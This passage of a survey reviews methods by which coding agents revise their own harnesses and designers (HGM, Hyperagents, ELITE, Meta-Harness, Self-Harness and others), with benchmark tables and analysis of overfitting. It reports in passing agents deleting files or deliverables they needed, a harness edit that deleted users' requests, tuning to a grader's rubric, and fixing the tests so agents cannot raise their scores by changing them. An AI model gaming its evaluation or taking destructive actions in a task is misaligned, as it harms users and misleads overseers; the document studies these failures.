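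The program chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's estimate, and the agent with the highest draw edits itself. The distribution is wide for a clade with few results, so a little-tested agent is sometimes chosen. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the program more often chooses the agents with the highest estimates.

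HGM also separates editing from testing. The DGM runs a batch of tests on each new agent, while HGM at each step either creates an agent or runs an existing one on a single task. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents. At 60 tests per agent, 800 tests would cover only 13.

#### How well the estimate predicts

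After each search, Wang and colleagues compared the value each method assigned to an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.78 for HGM. On Polyglot, it was 0.38, 0.27 and 0.63, respectively. To avoid circular reasoning, they calculated the HGM figures without the agent's own results or the branch containing its best descendant.

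These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weights, most of HGM's lead on SWE-bench disappears (0.51, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM), although its lead on Polyglot grows. Each method made predictions about its own family tree, so the figures do not compare the methods on the same agents. They still support the complaint that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform.

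#### Results and cost

Each method started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads the DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench. The Polyglot scores are consistent with a set of 59 exercises, in which case HGM's lead there is also two. Its advantage in time is much larger, but part of that comes from scheduling. HGM runs many edits and tests at once without waiting for a batch to finish, which would save time even if it chose parents no better than the DGM does.

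A newer comparison had similar results. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran both methods three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. HGM averaged 88.3% and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task. HGM took 16 hours and cost $30, while the DGM took 43 hours and cost $45. In one run each with Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM solved one more task than HGM. HGM is faster and somewhat cheaper, but neither study shows that it finds clearly better agents.

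Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search, with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, and the resulting agent roughly matched those engineers had already built. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, only slightly above what the much simpler mini-SWE-agent scored with the same model. On SWE-bench Lite tasks not used in the search, the new agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for the hand-built SWE-agent.

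### Hyperagents

HGM looks for agents with good descendants, but it still measures them all by coding scores. Hyperagents are meant for tasks where being good at the task may not make an agent better at editing code. A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent solves the task, and the designer, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta agent, edits the program, including its own code.

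The designer in a hyperagent also chooses what to change, whereas the DGM uses a fixed prompt to a separate model for this. The designer starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the results of earlier agents and the number of remaining rounds, and has a bash tool and a file editor. The first task agent makes a single model call and returns the reply.

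The archive works much as it does in the DGM. Zhang and colleagues keep the language model, the tasks, the grading and the rule for choosing parents fixed, both for safety and so that the agent cannot raise its score by changing the test.

On Polyglot, where task skill and editing skill overlap, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM, with their score on the full benchmark rising from 8.4% to 26.7%.

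The more important experiments used two other tasks. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

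Each method had five runs of 100 rounds, with both tasks in the same run. The table shows median scores on the test tasks.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed designer | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
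| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its replies were not in the format the grader required. If half the papers were accepted, as accuracy figures from one of the runs imply, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The gain in judging papers is therefore closer to 20 points than to 71.

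On the robot task, the hand-made reward function rewards height directly, and the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Jumping would get it higher, but it has to crouch first, which lowers its body. The best hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping, while the customised DGM often got no further than standing.

#### What the comparisons show

The version with a fixed designer did significantly worse on both tasks, which suggests that editing the designer helped. But the fixed designer is a weak baseline, since it had only its one-sentence instruction for the whole run. In most runs it could not get the task agent to answer in the right format.

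The customised DGM is a tougher comparison because Zhang and colleagues rewrote its fixed prompt by hand so that it diagnosed failures on the new tasks. Hyperagents had a higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant, and five runs per method are too few to detect a moderate advantage reliably. On this evidence, a designer that edits itself can replace the human work of adapting the prompt, but it has not been shown to outperform a prompt adapted by hand.

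The designers developed useful ways to track results. One was code that recorded scores and computed trends over recent generations. Another was a memory that held conclusions as well as numbers. In one entry, the designer noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was more balanced, and it planned to combine them. Version 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The designer recorded this as an overcorrection and tightened the criteria for rejection.

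### Measuring the designer with imp@k

To test designers directly, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A designer *M* gets a starting agent *A* and makes up to *k* new agents from it and its descendants. The measure is the gain of the best one:

imp@k(M, A) = max score(A′) − score(A), where A′ is any of the k new agents

If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25. The designer does not change during the test, so the result reflects its ability at that time. Zhang and colleagues picked the best agent on validation tasks and measured its gain on separate test tasks, which reduces the role of luck. They note that the measure treats a gain from 0.0 to 0.1 the same as one from 0.7 to 0.8, though the second may be much harder.

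The researchers applied the measure to a task that none of the designers had seen, grading solutions to math Olympiad problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most within a few generations. They then separated each hyperagent's two halves by carrying over only some of its code changes.

| Carried over from the earlier run | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
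|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Designer only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both halves | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the designer. Agents from the customised DGM, tested the same way, had a median imp@50 of zero. This is the strongest evidence here that a search can improve the ability to make better agents, because an early and a late designer worked on an unfamiliar task with the same starting agent and budget.

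The size of the benefit is harder to interpret because the starting grader again scored zero due to its output format. A designer could gain a lot by finding and fixing that fault, which the transferred designers had already encountered in paper review. The gain was smaller when the search started from a working grader. Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred designer with ProofAutoGrader, a hand-made grader, and after 200 rounds of search, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

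#### Whether the gains compound

A better designer makes improvement recursive only if it also helps produce even better designers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let the designers keep editing themselves for 200 rounds of math grading. Runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original one, but the difference was not significant.

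The head start was therefore mostly gone by the end, because an untrained hyperagent that can edit its designer caught up given enough rounds. The task may also have left little room for a larger difference, since ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same test questions.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that, across the field, some systems have become better at producing their next updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration.

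### Choosing edits without testing them

All these methods run agents on tasks to learn which edits to keep, and those runs account for much of the cost. Ren and colleagues ask whether an agent could choose edits by reading the code instead. Their method, ELITE, runs for ten generations of four steps each.

1. The agent examines its own code and a short history of past edits. It writes seven proposals, each aimed at a specific limitation.
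2. It implements each proposal in a separate copy of itself. Scripts discard copies that do not compile or that lack a required interface.
3. It reads the remaining versions and looks for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another. It then writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes.
4. Scripts check that the new agent starts and can call its tools. If it passes, it replaces its parent. If it fails, the parent stays.

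No agent attempts a benchmark task until the search is over. In one case, one copy had gained the ability to read a command's complete output, another reported whether the command had succeeded, and the combined agent could do both.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three searches per method. The DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks during their searches, while the other two benchmarks were new to all three methods.

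| Method | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the DGM and HGM on the 60 tasks they had practised on, and did better on the other two benchmarks. ELITE gained 26 points on the practice tasks without ever seeing results on them, so overfitting cannot explain most of the DGM's and HGM's gains there. The starting harness may have had a fault that mattered especially on SWE-Bench Pro.

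Ren and colleagues later tested the seven separate copies from the first successful generation of one search. Six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the combined agent scored 81.7%. When almost any sensible edit brings a large gain, the gain is weak evidence that the agent can tell good edits from bad ones. After this first step, the rest of the search added only five points, and the score dropped twice along the way.

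A test is more informative when it starts from a better harness. With Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, ELITE raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3% and improved the scores on the other two benchmarks by eight and six points.

The ablations suggest that reading code and running tests have different strengths. In one variant, Ren and colleagues tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in each generation and kept the best one. The final score on SWE-Bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but the scores on SWE-bench Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%) were lower than ELITE's. They ran this variant only once. Removing the scripted checks did far more damage, lowering the average across the three benchmarks to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The method therefore still needs to run the code, even though it doesn't use benchmark tasks.

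Those checks catch broken agents, but an edit that looks sensible, passes the checks and lowers performance will stay. ELITE keeps no archive of earlier versions to return to, though Ren and colleagues suggest adding one. They measured only how well the final agents solve tasks and did not use a measure like imp@k to compare how well the first and last agents design new ones. ELITE's results therefore show cheap repeated improvement but leave open whether it was recursive.

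## Revising a harness from complete records of its runs

The agent in ELITE chose its edits by reading its own code. Most harness designers built in 2026 also read records of the harness's runs. The designer is now usually a coding agent with access to a folder of these run records. Each one is the full log of one attempt at a task, including the model's replies, the tool calls, their outputs and the test results.

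Earlier designers received much less information. In Meta Agent Search, the designer got one overall score for each agent. AFlow added logs of predicted and expected answers, and the diagnosing model in the DGM read the record of a single failed task. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Meta-Harness* that one evaluation yields about 2,000 tokens of feedback in the prompt optimiser OPRO and up to 10 million in their own system. Ten million tokens is far more than fits in a prompt, so the designer has to search the records with command-line tools and choose what to open. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved a lot.

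### What a record shows and a score hides

In one of the runs that Xu published, GLM-5.3 worked in the 49-line seed harness. It had to search old US Treasury bulletins for US liabilities to the United Kingdom in 1986 and write the figure to a file. It scored 0, the same score it would have received for misreading a table.

According to the record, about nine minutes into the run the model listed every table title that mentioned the United Kingdom, and the harness added all 396,891 characters of output to the history. This increased the request size from about 81,000 tokens to 203,000. Three and a half minutes later the model found the correct figure, $90,815 million, but its next request exceeded the input limit, and the run aborted before the model could write the file.

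The fault lies in the line of code that appends outputs. GLM-5.3 had seen failures of this kind in its first batch of training tasks and, acting as the designer, replaced that line with something like this:

```
output = result of the command
if output is too long:
    save the full output to a file
    output = part of it + path of the file + "use a narrower command"
add output to history
```

In the revised harness, the model answered the same question correctly.

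Shah and Kathrotia warn that a designer reacting to each failure separately tends to add rules for random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, so it helps to read many records and see which problems recur. *HookEvo* (2026) gives its designer samples of successful and failed runs, the harness's code, and the outcome of the previous edit.

A designer with access to the records may not use them. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, had Claude Code review its own finished sessions on 30 SWE-bench Verified problems and propose changes to its harness. Most of the 125 proposals referred to something that had happened in the session. But 43 were about linting (automatic checks for common faults in code), and 18 of those recommended a practice regardless of what had happened.

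### What the designer reads and edits in Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness has a simple outer loop. The program stores the code, scores and run records of each harness it tests in a separate directory. The designer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can open any of these files. It follows a short set of instructions about where to write new harnesses and which files it must not change. No rule determines which earlier harness to build on, so the designer can choose any of them or start over.

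Each new harness is a single Python file that controls the prompts, memory, retrieval of earlier material and order of model calls. The program checks that the file loads and has the required functions, then tests it on the search tasks and stores the results. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. In the text classification and math experiments, the designer never saw the final test tasks.

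In the Terminal-Bench 2 search, the designer opened between 69 and 99 files per iteration, with a median of 82. About 41% of these files were code from earlier harnesses, 40% were run records, and only 6% were score summaries.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the records matter by limiting what the designer could read in a text classification experiment. Every version in the table except the last showed the designer the scores and code of earlier harnesses.

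| What the designer gets | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and code | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores, code and written summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores, code and full run records | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| No history (independent attempts) | 34.0% | 44.2% |

When the designer saw only scores and code, it did no better than when it made independent attempts. El and colleagues had also found that the designer in Meta Agent Search gained little from its archive of scored agents. Adding the run records made a large difference, and summaries did not replace them. But Lee and colleagues report no repeat searches, and better summaries might have helped more. The scores also come from the tasks used in the search, so they favour harnesses that happened to suit those tasks.

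### Results of Meta-Harness

#### Text classification

The classifier, GPT-OSS-120B, had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. It received labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selected what to store and what to show the classifier for each new case. On separate test questions, the chosen harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed method. It added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, while ACE added 50,800.

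Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The new harness scored two points below ACE on chemistry. The new harness's prompt first lists all possible labels, then shows the most relevant example for each label, and finally pairs similar examples that have different labels. This probably helps most when many labels are easy to confuse, as with the 215 criminal charges. The harness also led ACE on nine other classification datasets, by 73.1% to 70.2%.

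#### Math

In the math experiment, the harness could look up worked solutions in a collection of more than 500,000 problems and add some of them to the prompt. The designer produced 109 candidate harnesses over 40 iterations. The chosen harness uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and each group has its own rules for picking examples. The designer combined a good geometry rule from one line of candidates with a good combinatorics rule from another.

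This harness raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, compared with using no retrieval. The gains ranged from 1.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but the search had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B.

Much of the improvement came from having worked examples at all. Plain keyword search raised the average by 3.4 points, and picking the five most similar problems with an embedding model (which compares texts by meaning) raised it by 4.0. The designed rules therefore added about one point more than standard retrieval did. Their clearer advantage is consistency, since they helped all five models, while the embedding method slightly lowered the scores of two.

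#### Terminal-Bench 2

Here the search started from two existing harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the new harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 58.0% for Claude Code. Another hand-built agent, ForgeCode, scored 81.8% on the leaderboard, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the new harness scored 37.6% and the best hand-built one 35.5%.

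Both leads amount to about two tasks out of 89, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues defend reusing the tasks as common practice on a benchmark too small to split, and they checked the code for answers to particular tasks. Still, the result shows that the designer matched good engineers on a benchmark that both had used during development.

In this search's own runs, the starting harness scored 64.4%, and the designer's first six candidates all did worse. The first two each combined a bug fix with new instructions to clean up before finishing, and both lost about six points. The designer wrote in its notes that both had the clean-up instructions, and concluded that these had led the agent to delete files it still needed. It went back to the old prompt and kept only the bug fixes, and the score recovered to 63.3%.

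After three more failures, the designer stopped changing how the agent works and instead gave it more information at the start. The seventh candidate runs one command before the first model call and adds the output to the prompt. The output lists the working directory, its files, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. An agent usually spends two to four turns finding this out. This addition of about 80 lines gave the best result so far.

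The designer could have learned from scores alone that its first two candidates were bad, but not that the agent had been deleting files. The notes don't prove that each diagnosis was right. The six-point drops are large enough to take seriously, but a one-point difference comes from a single task and could easily be chance.

### Edits with predictions attached

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also had a designer work on Terminal-Bench 2, but they organised the evidence for it. A debugging agent reads the records and writes a report on each task and an overview of all the tasks. The designer starts with these reports and can open the original records to check a claim. GPT-5.4 solves the tasks, writes the reports and edits the harness.

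The harness consists of separate files for the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, subagents, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs before or after a step of the loop). For every edit, the designer must name the failure it addresses, the likely cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the program compares these predictions with the results and can undo edits that did not help.

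The starting harness, which had only a bash tool, solved 69.7% of the tasks. After ten iterations and about 32 hours, the best version solved 77.0%, a gain of about six or seven tasks out of 89. Codex solved 71.9%. As with Meta-Harness, the search and the final test used the same tasks. The designer also had a write-up of leading coding agents' techniques, which another agent had compiled from the web, so some of the improvement may come from engineers' published methods rather than the run records.

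In one task, for example, the agent had to rebuild a database from a damaged log. With the starting harness, it succeeded in one of two attempts. In the failed attempt, it guessed at missing rows and overlooked changes to existing ones, then checked only that the number of rows was right. The debugging agent grouped this attempt with other runs that had relied on a superficial check, such as whether a file exists. In response, the designer added eight rules, four of which applied to this task, and the agent then passed.

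The predictions show how well the designer understood its own edits. Of the tasks it expected an edit to fix, 33.7% started to pass in the next round, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting which tasks an edit would break, and had flagged only 11.1% of the tasks that stopped passing, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is probably because the designer works from records of past runs, and while a failed run contains clues about how to fix it, a successful one rarely shows which future edits would make the task fail.

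Lin and colleagues also added parts of the final harness to the starting one separately.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% |
| With the new long-term memory only | 75.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% |
| Complete new harness | 77.0% |

The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts make the agent check its work, so together they waste turns on repeated checks. They also conclude that the system prompt contributed little. The prompt's loss of 2.3 points amounts to only about two tasks, too few to show that its rules are harmful. Still, the loss is a reason not to trust an edit just because it fixed the failure it was written for.

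### Mining failures, proposing edits and testing for regressions

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) processes the records more heavily before the designer sees them. The method has three steps, and the same model solves the tasks and proposes the edits.

1. The program mines the failed runs for patterns. It labels each failure with what the grader rejected, what the agent did to cause it, and how directly that behaviour led to the failure. Failures with identical labels form a group.
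2. The model reads a description of the largest groups, along with behaviour worth preserving and earlier edits. It proposes several different edits, each as small as possible and aimed at one group.
3. The program tests each edit on the tasks that supplied the failures and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It merges the edits that pass into the next harness.

Let Δ_in be the change in the number of passes on the tasks that supplied the failures, and Δ_ho the change on the second set. The program accepts an edit only if

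Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

An edit that gains five passes on one set and loses one on the other is therefore rejected, while an edit that gains one and loses none is accepted. The rule blocks obvious trade-offs but accepts some useless edits. Suppose an edit has no real effect, and luck is equally likely to raise, lower or preserve each of the two counts. The chance that neither falls is 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9. Subtracting the 1/9 chance that neither changes leaves 1/3, so a third of such edits would be accepted. Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by repeating the tests.

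The experiments used three models and started from minimal harnesses. The table gives scores on the second set of tasks, which Zhang and colleagues call held-out. AppWorld tests agents on jobs that involve several simulated apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
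| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine scores rose, but the acceptance rule makes a fall unlikely because it uses these same tasks, which are held out only from the designer, to decide which edits to keep. The Terminal-Bench scores also come from only 21 tasks with two attempts each, so the 21-point gain for MiniMax corresponds to nine more successful attempts out of 42. The AppWorld gains are harder to attribute to luck because they are measured on 90 tasks.

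The accepted edits are short and differ between models. MiniMax often explored for so long that it never produced the required file. One edit to its harness adds an instruction to create a first version of the file early. Another turns on a limit in the harness, so that after 50 tool messages the agent is told to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step. Qwen once deleted the script it was supposed to deliver after a series of its own edits failed. An edit to its harness added middleware that, after a tool error, reminds the agent to create any missing file.

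Some newer systems produce similar repairs. The designer in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) reads the scores, code and run records of earlier candidates. One harness it designed catches empty submissions and tells the agent that it has not changed any source code. The DGM's final agent had a very similar check.

### An agent that edits the harness it runs on

Xu removes most of the structure that the other methods place around the designer. The same frozen model, running in the same version of the harness, first solves a batch of tasks and then tries to improve that harness. No other agent summarises the records, no list restricts which parts the model can edit, and no test compares the new version's score with the old one's.

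The tasks come from five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro, GAIA2 (requests in simulated phone apps), OfficeQA Pro (questions about Treasury documents) and τ³-Bench banking (conversations with a simulated bank customer). In each of five iterations, the agent attempts 12 new tasks from each benchmark. It then reads the records of all 60 runs, including their scores and the grader's comments. It also reads its own notes from earlier iterations and the record of its last editing session. It has almost no internet access while editing, so it has to rely on this material and what the model learned in training.

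The new version replaces the old one if it completes a trial run with a simulated model and stays within a limit on added lines. The limit falls in each iteration, like the learning rate when a neural network is trained:

a_t = 100 + 200 · (1 + cos(πt/4)), for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

This gives limits of 500, 441, 300, 159 and 100 lines. Deleted lines do not count toward the limits. Xu introduced the limit because, in an early trial without one, the harness grew to 1,210 lines and gained rules that fitted only individual tasks. In the reported runs, the limit mainly constrained the GLM models. GLM-5.3 added 498 lines in the first iteration, while GPT-5.6 Sol added 262 and then stayed far below every later limit. In its first run, Sol's harness grew from 49 lines to 279, 343, 394, 414 and 430.

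#### Results on held-out tasks

Xu tested the final harnesses on tasks the search had not used, drawn from the same five benchmarks. The production harness is Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models. The last column gives the change from the seed to the final harness, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Seed | Production harness | Final harness | Change from seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
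| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GLM-5.3 and Sol matched the production harnesses, with any real difference probably smaller than about four points either way. Sol's three runs finished within a point of each other, so its result does not depend on one lucky search. These figures are averages, and Sol's results differed widely between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, above the 78.2% it reached in Codex. On GAIA2, it did not improve and stayed ten points behind Codex.

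Almost all of Sol's gain came from runs that had crashed or timed out with the seed harness. The new harness let Sol finish but did not make its finished answers more accurate. By contrast, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from runs in which the seed harness had produced a wrong answer.

#### The mechanisms that emerged

Starting from the same 49 lines, the models added many of the same things:

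- All four models began to truncate long outputs in the first iteration.
- All four set time limits for commands within two iterations. In the seed, GLM-5.3-Flash had once waited 12 minutes for a command that started a mail service, until the whole task timed out. The later harness stopped the command after four minutes, and the model then started the service in the background.
- All four compacted the history when it approached the input limit. The GPT models did this by deleting older messages, at least in the runs that Xu analysed most closely. The GLM models kept every message and shortened old tool outputs.
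- Three models added a completion check. When a reply contains no tool call, the new harness returns it to the model and asks it to confirm that the required output exists.
- Sol turned this check into an independent review. The harness clears the conversation and gives the model only the original task and the files, so that it does not simply repeat its earlier reasoning.

On one question about currency holdings, Sol's first answer was 42,587. The review found that a later bulletin had revised the figures, and corrected the answer to 44,174. But Sol's first-run harness, which ran the review on every question in OfficeQA Pro, still scored about three points lower than the seed on that benchmark. Xu did not test the harness without the review, so it is unclear whether the review is worth the extra calls.

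#### Comparison with what engineers build

Codex and Claude Code also truncate outputs, limit how long commands can run, and let the model call a task's own tools directly. In one password-recovery task, GLM-5.3 printed about 6 MB of text with both the seed and Claude Code. The seed crashed, while Claude Code saved the output to a file and showed the model a short preview, and the model went on to solve the task. Most of the production harnesses' advantage over the seed comes from avoiding such basic failures, and the designed harnesses caught up by fixing the same failures.

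The experiment cannot show whether the models worked out these solutions from the records or reproduced them from training data, which contains plenty of agent code. Either way, the models did not invent a very different kind of harness. They never added skills, memory or subagents, although the editing instructions mentioned these as options.

The remaining differences come from implementation details. Codex starts services inside a terminal session, and they stop when the session ends, so it fails tasks that need a service to keep running afterward. Sol's harness avoids this problem but takes longer on each call to a task's tools, so it loses points on GAIA2 tasks with deadlines.

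It can also be more expensive to run. Providers charge much less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, because they can reuse stored computation. In two of Sol's three runs, the harness shortened older messages before every call, which changed that beginning each time. Those runs cost $650 and $624, while the third used a similar number of input tokens and cost $203. The model was not instructed to save money, and its test scores did not reflect the cost.

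#### Why GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness worse

Luna read the same kinds of records as Sol but drew the wrong conclusion. Its first version of history compaction protected only the system prompt and the task description, so the agent could lose information it needed and then had to look for it again. Luna interpreted the longer runs as pointless repetition. Over the next three iterations, it cut the history kept after compaction from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

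The damage was greatest in tasks where a user makes requests during the run. In 89 of 100 GAIA2 runs, the agent saw the user's request and then deleted it. The share of all runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Comparing the new version's scores with the old version's would probably have exposed the problem, but Xu's method accepts any version that runs.

Complete records therefore help only if the model can interpret them. The stronger model in each family gained more in this experiment, and *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, also finds that newer models generally do better.

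#### The out-of-distribution gain

Xu also tested the harness from Sol's first run on five benchmarks that were not used in the search. It averaged 70.9, compared with 58.5 for the seed, a gain of 12.5 points. Codex scored 71.2.

About 11 of those 12.5 points came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent answers research questions by searching roughly 100,000 web pages stored as files. The seed crashed on 65 of the 100 questions because a broad search can print millions of characters. The harness with truncated outputs answered 57 of those 65 correctly, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance. The large average gain therefore comes mostly from adding output truncation, which any production harness would already have.

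#### Two more iterations on new tasks

Xu then let Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash continue for two iterations on Claw-Eval, which includes many tasks with images and video. On these tasks, the scores rose by 10 and 17 points. GLM-5.3-Flash had no way to view images, so it added a tool for viewing them. Sol had been viewing the same frames repeatedly until time ran out, so it limited the number of images and set a deadline for answering.

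Sol's last edit also broke the harness on one category of GAIA2 tasks. In one record, the agent had asked a user a question and then placed an order without waiting for a reply. According to the messaging tool's description, sending a message ends the agent's turn, so Sol made the harness end the whole task at that point. But tasks in the affected category require the agent to keep working after its first message. The harness solved eight of the 20 test tasks in that category before the edit and none after it. The records Sol read for this edit included four GAIA2 tasks, none from that category.

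## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and other models

Sol's last edit suited the records Sol had read but broke a category of tasks missing from them. Every harness search runs this risk because it raises the score on a small set of tasks, while users care about all the others. Earlier transfer results were mixed. Meta Agent Search's math agents transferred best to other math benchmarks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent helped little on SWE-bench, and most of the gain Xu measured on new benchmarks came from truncating long outputs.

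### How a search overfits

A search overfits when it finds harnesses that score well on its own tasks for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. In the crudest case, the designer copies a file name or an answer from one task into the system prompt. But a search can also pick a harness that scored well by luck, or one that suits the format and grading of a single benchmark.

Luck alone can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose a search tests n harnesses on 50 tasks, and every harness has the same chance p of solving each task. The best score will then be, on average, about

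p + z_n · √(p(1 − p)/50)

The square root is the standard error of one score, and z_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With p = 0.5, the standard error is 7.1 points.

| Equally good candidates | z_n | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 61% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 64% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 66% |

A search over 60 harnesses, about as many as in a typical Meta-Harness run, would therefore show a gain of 16 points even if all the harnesses were equally good. On new tasks, the top-scoring harness would fall back to 50% on average.

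Luck usually matters less than this, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that every candidate gets the same result. But if every candidate passes 20 of the 50 tasks, fails another 20 and has an even chance of passing each of the other 10, the best of 60 candidates still gains about 7 points from luck. Adding tasks reduces this effect slowly, since it takes four times as many to halve the standard error.

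Running the winner again on the same tasks shows whether its score was luck, but not whether it relies on memorised answers, which work every time. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark reveal both problems, but not whether the harness is suited to the benchmark's format, because they share that format.

In *RRSI*, for example, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which a language model grades documents against a list of criteria. The resulting harness contained a 730-word working method that told the agent a strict rubric would decide its grade and listed what to cover for each item, such as the citation, the severity and the recommended fix.

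This raised the score from 89.4 to 93.0 on the tasks used in the search and from 86.9 to 89.2 on held-out tasks. On three benchmarks of other office work, the average gain was only 0.9 points. Another method, Test-Time Harness Evolution, added about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to marked-up versions of documents. Its harness scored 1.7 points lower on the other benchmarks than the starting harness.

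### Limits on what a search can change and keep

Xia and colleagues' own method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), lets the designer change any part of the harness but limits how much it changes at once and which changes survive. Regularisation is the usual term in machine learning for discouraging complexity so that a model doesn't fit noise. The largest number of edits in one candidate, in round t of T, is

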